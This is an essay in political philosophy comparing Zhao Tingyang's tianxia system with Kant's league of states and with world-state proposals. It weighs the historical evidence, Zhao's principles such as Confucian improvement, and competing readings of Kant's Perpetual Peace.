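# Tianxia, Kantian cosmopolitanism and the case for a world state

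## What are the proposals being compared?

Tianxia (天下), literally "all under heaven", is an ancient Chinese idea of the whole world as one political order. Since 2003 the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has turned it into a modern theory of world government. He presents this "tianxia system" as an alternative both to the present order of independent states and to Immanuel Kant's 1795 plan for perpetual peace. Other proposals come from cosmopolitan democrats, who want representative institutions above the state, and from world-state theorists. The latter, from Albert Einstein in the 1940s to the political scientist Alexander Wendt, have argued that humanity needs a single government or is bound to get one.

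All three proposals address the problem of how to keep peace among states that have no authority above them.

### Sovereignty, anarchy and the state of nature

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". A state with authority has a right to be obeyed, which a robber lacks even if he can force people to obey him. In modern states, this right comes from some body of law. The authority is supreme when nobody inside the territory ranks higher. Other states also may not interfere in how a sovereign state governs itself, and they respect this rule much as neighbours respect a law against trespass.

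Nearly two hundred such states exist side by side in what scholars of international relations call anarchy. They use the word to mean that no higher authority can give states orders, not that there is chaos. States still trade, sign treaties and exchange ambassadors, but when one breaks a treaty, the others have no world police to call.

Textbooks usually date this arrangement to the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties of Münster and Osnabrück that ended the Thirty Years War in 1648. On the standard account, the pope and the Holy Roman Emperor could no longer challenge the authority of Europe's rulers, and those rulers stopped intervening in one another's religious affairs. Historians have found many faults in this account. As Oxford University Press (2014) pointed out on its blog, neither treaty mentions state sovereignty as a principle of international organisation. Important elements of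 statehood are much older than 1648, and some authority above the state lasted long after it. The system became global only in the mid-twentieth century, when the European colonial empires broke up. Its main rules are now in the United Nations Charter, which prohibits attacks on a state's political independence and sharply restricts intervention in its affairs.

"Westphalian" is therefore best treated as the name of a model. Zhao (2009) uses it in roughly this way in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*. He blames the "spirit" of the treaties for the belief that no political horizon matters more than the nation-state's, and his complaint would hold even if the diplomats of 1648 had not intended to promote that belief.

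Nearly all of the debate also draws on the domestic analogy, which extends an argument about individuals to states. Philosophers call the condition of people who live without any government the "state of nature". Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that life in that condition would be so insecure that people would trade their liberty for the protection of a sovereign. States have no common superior either, so they live in a state of nature with one another. By the domestic analogy, they too should submit to a common power.

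Hobbes did not extend his argument for the state to a world government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he thought that states, despite their quarrels, still protect the industry of their subjects, which makes anarchy among states easier to bear than anarchy among persons. He expected states to manage with leagues, which he called profitable "for the time they last". Jean-Jacques Rousseau was more pessimistic, and thought that people had formed states to end private wars but had only started national wars a thousand times worse. Yet he didn't want a world government either, and put his hopes in better-governed states. Many later writers believe that nuclear weapons, which neither man had to consider, have made anarchy among states much harder to bear than Hobbes thought.

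### From alliance to world state

Plans for peace differ mainly in how much power they place above the state, and four arrangements are easy to confuse.

In an alliance, states promise to fight together, usually against another state. A league aims at peace among its own members. They agree to respect one another's freedom and perhaps to defend it, but each remains sovereign, and the league cannot coerce them. Kant's voluntary association of states is the classic example of a league.

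The members of a federation give certain powers to a common body and keep the rest. That body can use force to carry out its decisions. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, proposed something like this for Europe in 1713. The princes would enter a perpetual and irrevocable union and set up a permanent congress to judge their disputes. If a prince defied the congress, the others would make war on him together and share the expense.

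A unitary world state has no member states. Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian-born baron who took an active part in the French Revolution, wanted to abolish every existing state and place all individuals directly under a single republic. He argued that sovereignty belongs to the people and cannot be divided, so there can be only one sovereign, the human race.

The most important step is from league to federation, because a federation, unlike a league, has the right to coerce its member states. "World state" is a broader term than Cloots's example suggests. Wendt defines it as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and a federation could meet that definition if its members gave up their armies to the centre. Saint-Pierre's federation would not have met it, because his princes kept their armies.

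Cosmopolitanism is often discussed alongside these arrangements but is distinct from all of them. The word goes back to the fourth century BCE, when Diogenes the Cynic was asked where he came from and answered that he was a *kosmopolitēs*, Greek for "citizen of the world". He doesn't seem to have wanted a world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) distinguishes moral from political cosmopolitanism. Moral cosmopolitans believe that every person counts equally, whatever their citizenship. Strict ones hold that a starving stranger abroad has as strong a claim to aid as a starving neighbour, while moderate ones allow some extra duties to compatriots. Political cosmopolitans want institutions that all of humanity shares, which can be as modest as a court for war crimes or as ambitious as a central government.

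A person can accept the moral view without the political one, believing that everyone counts equally but that a world of decent, independent states serves everyone best. Very few cosmopolitans have defended a world state, and those who do tend to want one with limited powers and with sovereignty divided among levels of government.

### An old word and a modern theory

The term "tianxia" was in use for some three thousand years before Zhao wrote about it. It goes back to texts of the Zhou dynasty, which took power around 1046 BCE, and could mean the whole earth or, more narrowly, the realm that the Chinese ruler governed. Some imperial scholars pictured it as concentric rings, with the court's lands at the center and barbarians at the outer edge. William Callahan, in *Chinese visions of world order* (2008), says the concept was key to how Chinese empires governed and understood themselves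 for more than two millennia.

The word remained in active use after the empire fell, and Rigby's *Tianxia 天下* traces it through the twentieth century. Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, took as his slogan *tianxia wei gong*, "the world is for all". Republican intellectuals with wide foreign interests called their English-language journal *T'ien Hsia Monthly*. During the brief thaw of 1956 and 1957, the editor Chu Anping warned that the Communist Party was making China a *dang tianxia*, a "party empire". The authorities branded him a rightist, and after that the term largely disappeared from public discussion.

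Li Shenzhi and Sheng Hong suggested tianxia as an organising principle for international relations before Zhao did. According to *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong* (Hopwood-Phillips, 2025), Chinese scholars looking for an alternative to the American-led order took a new interest in their ideas in the late 1990s. But Zhao gave tianxia its fullest philosophical form, which he set out in Chinese papers in 2003 and in a 2005 book, *The Tianxia System: An Introduction to the Philosophy of a World Institution*. Two journal articles introduced it to English readers, *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’ (Tian-xia,天下)* (Zhao, 2006) and the 2009 *Diogenes* article, which he described as a newly written and improved version. In 2021 the University of California Press published his *All under Heaven: The Tianxia System for a Possible World Order*, a translation of a 2016 Chinese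 book.

Zhao uses "tianxia" to mean three things at once: the earth, the "hearts" of all peoples (their willing support), and a political institution for the world. He thinks a world exists in the full sense only when all three are present, which is why he calls today's world a "non-world". A conqueror who seized all the land on earth would still lack the other two.

Zhao openly presents this as an ideal. He writes that every Chinese dynasty tried to apply the concept and none realised it, although he thinks China came close before 221 BCE, when the Qin emperor replaced its many sub-states with central rule. Evidence that imperial China was often violent counts heavily against his picture of Chinese history. It counts less against the theory, because the theory is a proposal that can be assessed separately, except where he uses the history to show that tianxia can work.

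Other modern Chinese authors use "tianxia" differently. The historian Xu Jilin defends a "New Tianxiaism" whose universal values are not specifically Chinese, and he wrote in 2012 that if rediscovering tianxia meant building a culture in opposition to mainstream world civilisation, China would be better off without it. President Xi Jinping's government uses the phrase "all under heaven as one family" in its foreign policy. Hopwood-Phillips, who is hostile to the whole genre, treats Zhao's work as a defence of that policy, and Callahan concluded that tianxia would replace American hegemony with a new one. Zhao denies that he wants Chinese dominance.

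Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller, political scientists based in the United States, are less enthusiastic about Zhao's theory. In *Reconceptualizing International Order* (2024), they count it among four prominent Chinese accounts of world order. Another is by Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, who wants a leading state to earn its authority by moral conduct. Yan does not regard Zhao as a thinker about international relations, and has said that Zhao's books are "about philosophy, rather than about the real world". That description seems fair, and it is also a reason to compare Zhao with Kant.

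### What each side proposes

Kant wanted every state to have a republican constitution, one that separates the making of laws from their execution and rests on law to which citizens could consent. Republican states would join a voluntary league to keep the peace, and foreigners would have a right to visit any country without meeting hostility. Kant also described a world republic, in which states would live under enforceable public law. Scholars disagree about how that ideal fits with the league.

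Cosmopolitan democrats, the best known of whom is the British political theorist David Held, propose extending democratic representation and accountability to institutions above the state. People would then have a say in world affairs as world citizens, not only through their own governments. States would survive but lose some of their traditional sovereign powers.

World-state theorists go further. Some argue that a world state is necessary. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, Einstein called for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. Wendt instead predicted a world state, arguing in 2003 that struggles for recognition among states, together with changes in military technology, make one inevitable.

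Zhao proposes a world institution that ranks above states, modeled on the early Zhou dynasty. Peoples would run their own economies and cultures as sub-states, while a world government would keep the peace and judge whether each sub-state was legitimate. The world government's own legitimacy would rest on the people's heart (*minxin*), meaning their willing allegiance, which Zhao thinks careful observers can detect better than elections can. Xiong and colleagues read him as leaving open whether the result would be a world state or a worldwide confederation.

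Zhao claims two advantages for tianxia over its Western rivals. The first is that politics is judged from the standpoint of the whole world, which he calls "worldness". He argues that the largest unit in Western political theory is the country, and that even the most generous Western schemes never get beyond alliances or unions of countries. He calls this standpoint "internationality". His standard example is the United Nations, where governments bargain over their own interests and nobody has the job of looking after the world.

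Part of that is a claim about the history of ideas, which already looks shaky. Dante argued for a universal monarch in the early fourteenth century, and Cloots for a universal republic in the 1790s, and both reasoned from humanity as a whole. The more interesting part is whether someone who starts with the world would end up with different, or better, institutions than someone who starts with states and asks how to stop them fighting.

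The other advantage is that tianxia includes every people without converting any of them. Zhao describes its principle as the "exclusion of nothing and nobody", meaning that no people counts as foreign or pagan, and none is essentially incompatible with the rest. He accuses Western universalists of extending their own values to everyone else. Under tianxia, he says, peoples may learn values from one another but may not impose them, so the centre could set an example but could not send missionaries. This promise is attractive but hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because Zhao's world government has to decide which sub-states are legitimate. It cannot do that without some standard of its own, which a people with different values may not share.

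## How is the tianxia system meant to work?

Zhao's theory begins with the story of how a small tribe, the Zhou, overthrew the Shang some three thousand years ago. According to the 2009 article, the Shang had led an alliance of tribes for centuries, and their last king was powerful, cruel and fond of war. The Zhou rebelled with the help of several other tribes and destroyed the huge Shang army. Zhao (2008), in *天下体系的一个简要表述* ("A Brief Statement of the Tianxia System"), adds that most of the Shang troops changed sides, so a single battle decided the war.

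After their victory, the Zhou numbered fewer than 70,000 by Zhao's figures and had to lead about 1,000 tribes of different cultures and ethnic origins, including more than a million Shang. Until then the strongest tribe had led by frightening the rest, but the Zhou were far too few to do that. They needed an arrangement that the others would accept out of self-interest. Zhao credits the Duke of Zhou and his circle with devising one that treated the whole known world as one political unit and gave each member enough power and benefit to make joining clearly better than staying outside.

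Zhao thinks this accident explains why Chinese political thought started from the world while Greek thought started from the city-state. The Zhou were outnumbered, and offering good terms was the easiest way for them to rule. This explanation is easier to believe because it doesn't assume that they were unusually kind. It also means that the system suited a leader who could not dominate the others, and that a leader strong enough to do so would have less reason to offer it.

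### The six parts of the Zhou design

Zhao's 2009 article describes the system in six points, the first being that it was a monarchy with some aristocratic elements. It was also an open network of sub-states under a world government. The number of sub-states depended on the variety of cultures, nations and terrain, and any nation could join if it was at peace with the members. In the 2008 paper he writes that each sub-state was a small copy of the whole, so any of them could in principle become the new centre without changing the system. The king and the lords therefore had a reason to look after their reputations.

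Zhao's third point concerns the powers of the world government, which made universal laws, kept the peace, settled disputes between sub-states and controlled shared resources such as rivers, lakes and minerals. In a modern version, Zhao suggests, the shared resources would include outer space, the oceans, oil and nuclear materials. The world government also decided whether each sub-state was legitimate, supervised social and political conditions there, and could send a punitive expedition against one that broke the universal law. If the world government betrayed justice or abused its position, it lost its legitimacy and revolution became justified.

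The sub-states ran their own economies and kept their own culture, norms and values. They owed the common system contributions in proportion to their output and natural resources, as well as help with disasters and water control. In the 2006 article Zhao wrote that the centre never interfered unless one sub-state declared war on another. But a power to supervise "social and political conditions" would allow much more interference than that. He does not say where supervision stops and self-government begins, so it is hard to tell how much freedom the sub-states had.

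Fifth, the system deliberately balances strength between the king and the sub-states. The king commanded six armies, a large sub-state three, a medium one two and a small one just one. A single large sub-state that rebelled would lose, but two could match the king, and three would outnumber him by nine armies to six. Zhao's idea is that the centre could put down one ambitious lord but could not survive a general revolt, though such a balance might not prevent tyranny. The king's own territory was also the largest, but not overwhelmingly so. It was about twice the size of a large sub-state according to the 2009 article, and about four times the area according to the 2008 paper. Because the sub-states kept armies, the system would not have been a world state in Wendt's sense.

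Finally, people could move to any state they liked and work there. *All under Heaven*, the historian Zarrow's (2025) review of Zhao's 2021 book, gives an example from the book: a minister who had lost his position could move to another vassal state, and nobody regarded him as having gone "outside".

The system eventually failed, and Zhao says, with some irony, that it was too good to last. The centre had left itself too weak to control the system's strongest members. It rewarded the lords and rarely punished them, ran out of land to grant, and in the end could no longer pay for its own role. Several sub-states then tried to become superpowers, and in 221 BCE one of them, Qin, conquered the rest. Zhao treats this as a flaw that a new design would have to fix, but the obvious fix, a stronger centre, would upset the balance he admires.

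### How good is the evidence?

Zhao takes the design from the *Book of Documents*, the *Institutions of Zhou* and the *Book of Rites*. His army figures come partly from the *Institutions of Zhou*, which modern scholars generally date to the fourth century BCE or later, at least six centuries after the conquest. His other early source for these figures is an entry for 559 BCE in the *Commentary of Zuo*. The number of tribes comes from books of the third and early first centuries BCE.

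Zhao's figures are also hard to reconcile. He estimates that the king's six armies had 60,000 to 75,000 soldiers, about the same as his estimate for the entire Zhou tribe at the time of the conquest. Either the king recruited heavily from other peoples, or the army figure describes a later period, perhaps only a later ideal.

The most reliable surviving writing from the early Zhou is on bronze vessels and bells. Khayutina (2021), in *The Beginning of Cultural Memory Production in China*, used these inscriptions to study how the memory of the conquest was passed down through the dynasty's first centuries, and found that the royal house had a policy of cultivating it. So the founding story is at least partly the Zhou rulers' own account.

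*Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records a discussion of the German edition of Zhao's book at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019, where Zhao heard such doubts in person. Sun Xiangchen of Fudan University said that China's historical record becomes reasonably clear only when the Zhou were already in decline, and that the tianxia age looks more like a Confucian ideal than a period anyone can reconstruct. Even taken at face value, he added, it lasted only 275 years, and the Roman Empire lasted longer. Zhao answered that the model lasted 800 years, because the lords who fought one another in the later centuries wanted to lead the old system, not replace it. Ralph Weber of the University of Basel complained that Zhao relies almost entirely on Chinese scholarship and treats ancient schools that disagreed as if they complemented one another.

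Zhao conceded that much of the theory is his own reinvention, though he said the concept of tianxia is a real Zhou creation, and he left checking the history to historians. He can therefore no longer count the centuries of peace he attributes to the Zhou as a successful trial of his design.

### Land, hearts and an institution

Zhao most wants to keep the Zhou idea of a world with three layers: land, hearts and an institution. Even if everyone on earth felt they were one people, they would not make a world in his sense until they had built the institution.

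Zhao cites Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, who wrote that gaining all under heaven means having a way of governing that all people accept, not making them hand over their land. The land already exists, but people have to create the other two layers. Zhao puts the institution first, writing in the 2008 paper that a world institution comes before the world.

Zhao makes popular support the ground of legitimacy, yet he expects the institution to come before that support. The founding story helps explain this order. The Zhou could not wait for a thousand tribes to feel like one people, so they offered terms good enough to win the tribes' loyalty afterwards. Zhao's plan likewise doesn't require global solidarity beforehand, but somebody must set up the institution before anyone can know whether people will support it.

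### Order from above, ethics from below

Zhao divides political life into all-under-heaven, states and families, whereas he thinks Western theory divides it into nation-states, communities and individuals. In his scheme, political order extends from the world down to the family, while ethics extends from the family up to the world.

Zhao starts at the top because he thinks large societies set the conditions for small ones. He quotes Lü Buwei, a Qin prime minister of the third century BCE, who held that no state is safe when the world is in disorder and no family survives when its state is in turmoil. He also draws on Mozi, a philosopher of the fifth century BCE, who thought disorder came from clashing interests and opinions. Putting families together does not remove these clashes, so it does not make a peaceful society, and for the same reason a union of states does not make a peaceful world.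 On this argument, order has to come from a common leadership. The world is too big for one government to manage directly, so sub-states and smaller units govern in the same way at lower levels.

Zhao therefore sets a demanding test, under which an institution is good if and only if it can work at every level. He criticises democracy because countries that practise it at home reject it in relations between states.

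Ethics runs in the opposite direction, from the family up to the world, because Zhao considers the family the natural home of love, mutual concern and obligation. People learn to care for others there, and Confucians wanted rulers to govern a state, and eventually all under heaven, as one runs a family. Zarrow points out that this makes the emperor a parent, while the political order coming down from the world protects each household. In Zhao's view, the political and ethical movements also correct each other. He wrote in 2009 that a political system is valid if and only if it is also a suitable ethical system.

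The family is a weak model for a world government. Parents look after a few people whom they know and love, and no official could feel that way about billions of strangers. Parents also rule over children who can't yet judge for themselves. Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, pressed this point in Berlin, saying that Confucian ethics assumes the father knows what is best for the family and the ruler knows what is best for the people. If the people know too little, they can't tell whether the ruler is good, and if they know enough, it is unclear why they should obey him.

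Zhao agreed that hierarchy is a serious fault in Confucian ethics and said that one of his aims was to remove it. When another participant asked how political legitimacy relates to ethical rightness, he replied that the principles of the new tianxia are political and independent of ethical claims, and that ethical value is only a by-product. This is very hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2009. The later position seems easier to defend, because it doesn't require the world to resemble a household, but it gives up half of the two-way scheme.

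### Three principles for a new tianxia

The modern version of the tianxia theory has three "constitutional concepts": internalisation of the world, relational rationality and Confucian improvement. The sociologist Hanafi interviewed Zhao about it in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (2024).

Internalising the world means bringing every nation into one shared system, so that no "negative externalities" remain. This is the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a decision, such as smoke that drifts from a factory into the next town. If everybody belongs to the same "us", no loss falls on outsiders. Zhao likes to illustrate this with an old story about a man from the state of Jing who lost his bow and did not look for it, saying that another man of Jing would find it. Confucius remarked that the man should have left out "of Jing".

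Members of the system could still harm one another. A factory can poison a village in its own country, and shared citizenship doesn't help the villagers unless some authority makes the owner stop or pay. Inclusion gives the villagers a place to complain, but the system also needs rules that provide a remedy.

In the Berggruen Institute's *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos*, Zhao defines relational rationality as putting the reduction of mutual hostility ahead of the pursuit of self-interest. This makes people much more averse to risk. Suppose a country could gain 2 units from building a dam, with a one-in-ten chance of starting a war in which it would lose 10. The expected loss is 1, so a country calculating only its self-interest would expect a net gain of 1 and build. Under relational rationality, it would first ask how to avoid making an enemy of the country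 downstream, and would probably wait for an agreement.

Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at the University of Kassel, wondered whether this requires a second kind of rationality. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that self-interested people do best if they restrain themselves, because others will then trust them and work with them. Zhao replied that self-interest can produce a fair split (1 + 1 = 2), mutual ruin (1 − 1 = 0) or a winner who takes everything (2 + 0 = 2), while good relations can make 1 + 1 = 3, a deliberately wrong sum. He gave examples from Chinese villages, where neighbours used to help build one another's houses and took turns with the harvest without keeping accounts.

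Those examples are attractive, but they tend to support Pfannkuche. Villagers deal with the same people all their lives, and a man who never helps with the harvest will soon get no help with his own, so self-interest already gives them good reason to cooperate. Rivals who distrust each other and may never need each other's help would be a harder test.

Confucian improvement is the most precise of the three. Zhao takes it from a line in the *Analects* where Confucius says that a person who wants to be established also establishes others. Zhao tightens this into the condition that X gains if and only if Y gains. He offers it as an alternative to the standard test in economics, the Pareto improvement, which requires that at least one party gains and nobody loses.

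Suppose that two countries each start with a benefit of 3, written (3,3), and consider four possible changes.

| New outcome | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| (5,3) | Yes | No, because only one side gains |
| (4,4) | Yes | Yes |
| (8,4) | Yes | Yes |
| (5,2) | No | No |

A move to (5,3) passes Pareto's test because it hurts neither country, but it fails Zhao's because the second country gains nothing. The move to (4,4) passes both. Both outcomes add up to 8, so if the winner at (5,3) could transfer 1 unit, the two countries would reach (4,4). If the benefit can't be transferred, Zhao's condition blocks a change that would have helped one country and harmed neither. The condition also gets harder to meet as the number of countries grows, because he requires all the others to gain too, so a project that helped every country but one would fail.

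This idea is not very new when applied to a single change. Zhao calls it a strengthened Pareto improvement, and in Berlin he described it as a Pareto improvement for everyone at once. The "only if" is the distinctive part. He wants institutions under which nobody can gain alone, so that the best way for X to get ahead is to help Y. For instance, if two countries must split the proceeds of a joint project equally, each wants the total to grow, whoever does the work.

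The condition ignores how gains are divided. In the row with (8,4), both countries gain, but one gains five times as much. Pfannkuche pointed out that even slavery allows for Pareto improvements, and Zhao's stricter test has the same problem, because a rule that allows only mutual gains protects whatever people already have, including what they took by force. If a master has 9 and a slave has 1, a change to (10,2) passes because both are better off. Freeing the slave, at (7,5), fails because the master loses, even though the total rises from 10 to 12.

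Luise Müller of the Technical University of Dresden made a similar point when she asked what baseline Zhao would use to measure an advantage. He didn't give one. He answered the complaint about equality by saying that Confucian improvement cannot deliver a perfectly just society but is still better than Pareto's test, and that too much enthusiasm for equality could ruin civilisation. That reply doesn't address the worst case, because someone who accepts unequal incomes can still want a principle that permits the abolition of slavery.

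Müller also asked what would make people stick to such a scheme. She used Rousseau's example of hunters who can each catch a hare alone but need one another to catch a deer. They all prefer the deer, but a hunter who suspects the others will leave does better to take a hare. The hunt can therefore fail even when everyone knows that cooperating would be best for all of them. She asked whether the answer was a central power that punishes defectors, altruism, or something else. Zhao said that altruism is too rare and that he trusts neither political authority nor the mass of voters. He hoped for a world constitution guided by knowledge, but admitted that he had no practical strategy.

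### What Zhao leaves open

He admitted in the 2008 paper that he had still not thought through how to turn the theory into institutions, and said that philosophers could not do it by themselves. He considers the six-part design too old for today's world, so it does not fill this gap.

Zhao would add a layer above the existing states, with a world constitution, to handle problems such as climate change, nuclear weapons, financial crises and artificial intelligence. Each state would keep control of its domestic affairs, and he said in Berlin that he did not want to found a world state or abolish nations. The one mechanism he has worked out in detail is a voting scheme in which expert committees can veto what the public chooses. Unlike the old tianxia, the new one would have no monarch. In an exchange with the French political philosopher Régis Debray in the magazine *Noema*, Zhao wrote that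 "the system itself is king" and compared the new tianxia to Switzerland, where the central government in Bern mostly coordinates.

Debray asked what language the constitution would be written in, which supreme court would enforce it, who would nominate the judges and where the capital would be. Zarrow finds that Zhao says little about the political structure of the new order and nothing about its economy. Even a favourable review of Zhao's *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* in the Asian Review of Books observes that he doesn't explain how to bring this order about. Christian Neuhäuser of the Technical University of Dortmund asked where large companies would fit, since by his count they make up more than two-thirds of the world's 200 largest economies. Zhao replied that he was embarrassed to have studied them so little.

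Nobody can judge a world government without knowing who commands its forces, who decides that a sub-state has lost its legitimacy, and how people can remove the government if it goes wrong. The gaps about the choice of a capital and perhaps the place of companies are less serious and can wait. Under the Zhou design, the answers to the three main questions lay in the king, his six armies and the right of revolt. Zhao has dropped the king without saying who would take over his powers.

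## Did Kant propose only a league of states?

Zhao makes two complaints about Kant. The broader one is that Western thought, Kant's included, never gets beyond alliances or unions of states. In 2009 he listed Kant's perpetual peace among the failed attempts to unify the world, and blamed their failure on the lack of a political philosophy for the world as a whole. The narrower complaint, which he made in 2020 in the exchange with Debray, is that Kant's peace depends on similar cultures and religions and so cannot deal with clashes of civilisations.

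Kant's writings give some support to the first complaint and very little to the second.

### The three definitive articles

Kant published *Toward Perpetual Peace* in 1795 and laid it out like a peace treaty of his time. Six preliminary articles list practices states should give up, such as keeping standing armies, buying or inheriting other states, and interfering by force in another state's constitution. Three definitive articles describe the institutions a lasting peace requires.

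The first definitive article of Kant's *On Perpetual Peace* (trans. Ian Johnston, 2012) requires every state to have a republican constitution, under which its members are free as human beings, subject to one common system of law, and equal as citizens. Kant expects such states to be peaceful because the people who would have to fight and pay for a war must first consent to it. A ruler who owns his state gives up none of his dinners, hunts or palaces when he declares war, so he can start one as casually as a pleasure outing.

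Kant distinguished a republic from a democracy. He thought that democracy in the strict sense, where everyone helps to make and carry out the laws, was a form of despotism, because "all" could then act against anyone who disagreed. He wanted representation and a separation of powers, and he believed that even a king could govern in something like this spirit. He noted that Frederick the Great of Prussia at least called himself the highest servant of the state.

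The second definitive article bases the law of nations on what most translators call a "federation of free states", but Kant is describing a league. It would aim to end all wars, whereas a peace treaty ends only one. Its members would keep all their powers and would not have to submit to common laws backed by force. Kant hoped that a powerful and enlightened people would one day form a republic and that other states would gradually join it in the league.

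The third definitive article gives individuals a right of hospitality. The people of a country may not treat a peaceful foreigner as an enemy, though they may turn him away if this will not cause his death. He has a right to visit and to try to deal with them, but not to stay as a guest. Kant derives this right from the shape of the earth, since people on a globe can't spread out forever and must eventually put up with one another. He adds that nobody originally had a better claim than anyone else to a particular place on it.

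This right is a difficulty for Zhao because it holds between a person and a state, not between states. A shipwrecked sailor has it against the state where he lands, as a human being, whatever country he comes from. In a footnote, Kant describes individuals and states together as citizens of "a universal human state". He also hoped that peaceful visits between distant peoples would lead to relations under public law and bring humanity closer to a cosmopolitan constitution. But the right is limited. A government can refuse entry to nearly everyone, and Kant names no court where the sailor could complain.

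### A league in place of a world republic

Zhao has a better case on the league, and the most important passage for it is 8:357. (Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the standard German edition.) Kant begins there with the domestic analogy. He writes that, according to reason, states can leave a condition of nothing but war only in the way individuals did. They must give up their lawless freedom, accept enforceable public laws and form a state of nations, which would keep growing until it included every people on earth.

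Kant thinks a world republic is right in theory, but states reject it in practice because of their own idea of the law of nations. He concludes that, if all is not to be lost, the "positive idea of a world republic" has to give way to its "negative surrogate", a lasting and ever-expanding league that prevents war. This substitute is negative because it only holds back hostility and places no law above the states. Kant admits that war could still break out under it at any time.

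Many readers have found this inconsistent. In 1793 Kant wrote an essay against the saying that something may be right in theory but of no use in practice, yet two years later he seemed to drop the theory he thought right because governments disliked it.

The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant did not drop the idea of a world republic. Kant writes that states refuse one now, and that therefore only a league can begin to restrain them. He never writes that the idea is bad or that states will always refuse it. On Kleingeld's reading, the league is the first step and the goal is a world federation with power to enforce its laws. She finds the same goal in other passages, such as 8:379, where Kant says that justice requires a state to unite with others, near or distant, to settle their conflicts by law.

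This seems the natural reading of 8:357, since Kant would hardly have called the league a substitute if he had thought it better than the world republic.

### Is a state of states a contradiction?

An earlier passage, at 8:354, seems to be much stronger evidence against Kleingeld's reading. Kant writes there that peoples should form a league, which would not have to be a state of peoples, because that would involve a contradiction. He argues that every state contains a superior, who makes the laws, and an inferior, the people, who obey them. Many peoples in one state would therefore be only one people, but the law of nations is supposed to deal with separate states.

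Interpreters have often concluded that Kant thought a state of states was logically impossible, and some translators have encouraged this reading. In H. B. Nisbet's widely used version, Kant calls the idea of an international state contradictory. In Jonathan Bennett's plain-English edition, Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010), the league "couldn't be" an international state, and Bennett omits Kant's reason because he finds it obscure. Johnston and Kleingeld both translate the line to mean only that the league does not need to be one.

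Kleingeld thinks a single world state is conceivable but contradicts the subject Kant was discussing, the law of nations, because it would leave no separate states for that law to govern. Someone who wanted fair rules for trade between companies would make a similar mistake by proposing to merge them all. She adds that if Kant had thought a state of states inconceivable, he would have had no reason to explain, three pages later, that states do not want one.

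Kant also writes that states should not "fuse" into one, but this need not rule out every form of world government. At 8:367 he objects to a universal monarchy in which one power has absorbed the rest. He preferred separate states, even with the danger of war, because he expected such a monarchy to end in "soulless despotism". A federation that states join freely need not come about in that way. As Kleingeld points out, Kant mentioned the American union in 1797 without criticising it, which would be odd if he objected to every transfer of sovereignty.

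Other scholars doubt that sovereignty can be divided so easily. Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019), in *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations?*, holds that sovereignty in Kant's sense is indivisible. On her reading, a world republic and a state of states are equivalent, because both have one supreme power, however it arranges its offices. She thinks reason alone, without regard to history, would prescribe a single world republic. But many states already exist, each with a legal order that expresses the united will of its people. Once Kant takes this into account, his principles allow only a peaceful federation, which may or may not develop into a closer union.

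Caranti argues in *The Kantian Federation* that a state remains sovereign only if it keeps the exclusive right to decide on the use of force abroad, whatever else it gives up. That seems correct, and it shows how much Kant was asking of states, since the lawless freedom they are supposed to give up at 8:357 includes the freedom to make war. It doesn't show that he had abandoned the world republic. Caranti agrees that Kant never stopped believing that only a world republic or a coercive federation could guarantee peace, and thinks Kant kept hoping that states might one day choose to enter one.

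### From a coercive federation to a voluntary congress

Kant had once proposed something stronger than a league. In "Idea for a Universal History" (1784), he predicted that the hardships of war would eventually drive states to leave their lawless condition, as individuals had done, and join a federation with common laws and a "united power" to back them. He named Saint-Pierre as a predecessor.

By 1795 Kant had moved to the league. Two years later, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he called it a congress and made it looser still. It was now a voluntary coalition that its members could dissolve at any time and would have to renew from time to time. He contrasted it with the union of the American states, which its members cannot dissolve because it rests on a constitution. He also gave a new reason for caution, arguing that a state covering the whole earth would be too large to govern or to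 protect all its members, while several very large states would go to war with one another. He concluded that perpetual peace can never be fully achieved, but that people have a duty to keep approaching it.

Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, denies that Kant changed his mind. The German word *Bund* can mean a loose league or a federation that enforces its laws, so the word alone does not show which he meant in 1784. Katz relies mainly on a distinction between what Kant expected to happen and what he thought people ought to do. Kant believed that quarrelsomeness helps drive people into civil society, but he did not conclude that people ought to be quarrelsome. In the same way, Katz suggests, history may push states through a coercive federation like Saint-Pierre's on the way to the voluntary congress they ought to form. He finds this congress in the essay's eighth thesis, where Kant looks forward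 to a national constitution that is both internally and "externally perfect".

The distinction is sound, but it is hard to believe that Kant used it this way. It would be strange for states to accept common laws backed by power and then perfect the arrangement by removing that power. Katz's reading also reverses the order of 8:357, where the league is a substitute for the world republic.

Katz has a better argument about Saint-Pierre, taken from Caranti's earlier work. In 1795 Kant mocked the jurist Hugo Grotius and others as "sorry comforters", because rulers always quoted them to justify wars. Kant therefore had reason to distrust a federation like Saint-Pierre's, which would keep the peace by going to war. But he wrote this eleven years after the essay in dispute, so he may just as well have changed his mind in between.

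### Why states may not force one another to join

On Kleingeld's account, Kant gave up the coercive federation because he saw that the domestic analogy fails at one point. For Kant, a person in the state of nature threatens his neighbours simply because no law binds him, so they may force him either to join them under a common law or to move away. Kant denies states the same right against one another because, he writes at 8:355–6, they already have a legal constitution within their borders and so have "outgrown" coercion by others who want to bring them under a wider law.

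The metaphor of growth explains very little, so Kleingeld supplies an argument. When individuals form a state, Kant counts it as progress even if the state is a bad one, because they had no law before. But existing states already have laws. If the strongest powers force a small republic into a world federation and write the federation's laws to suit themselves, the republic's citizens may lose rights they already had. There is no reason to assume that the strong states are more just than the weak one.

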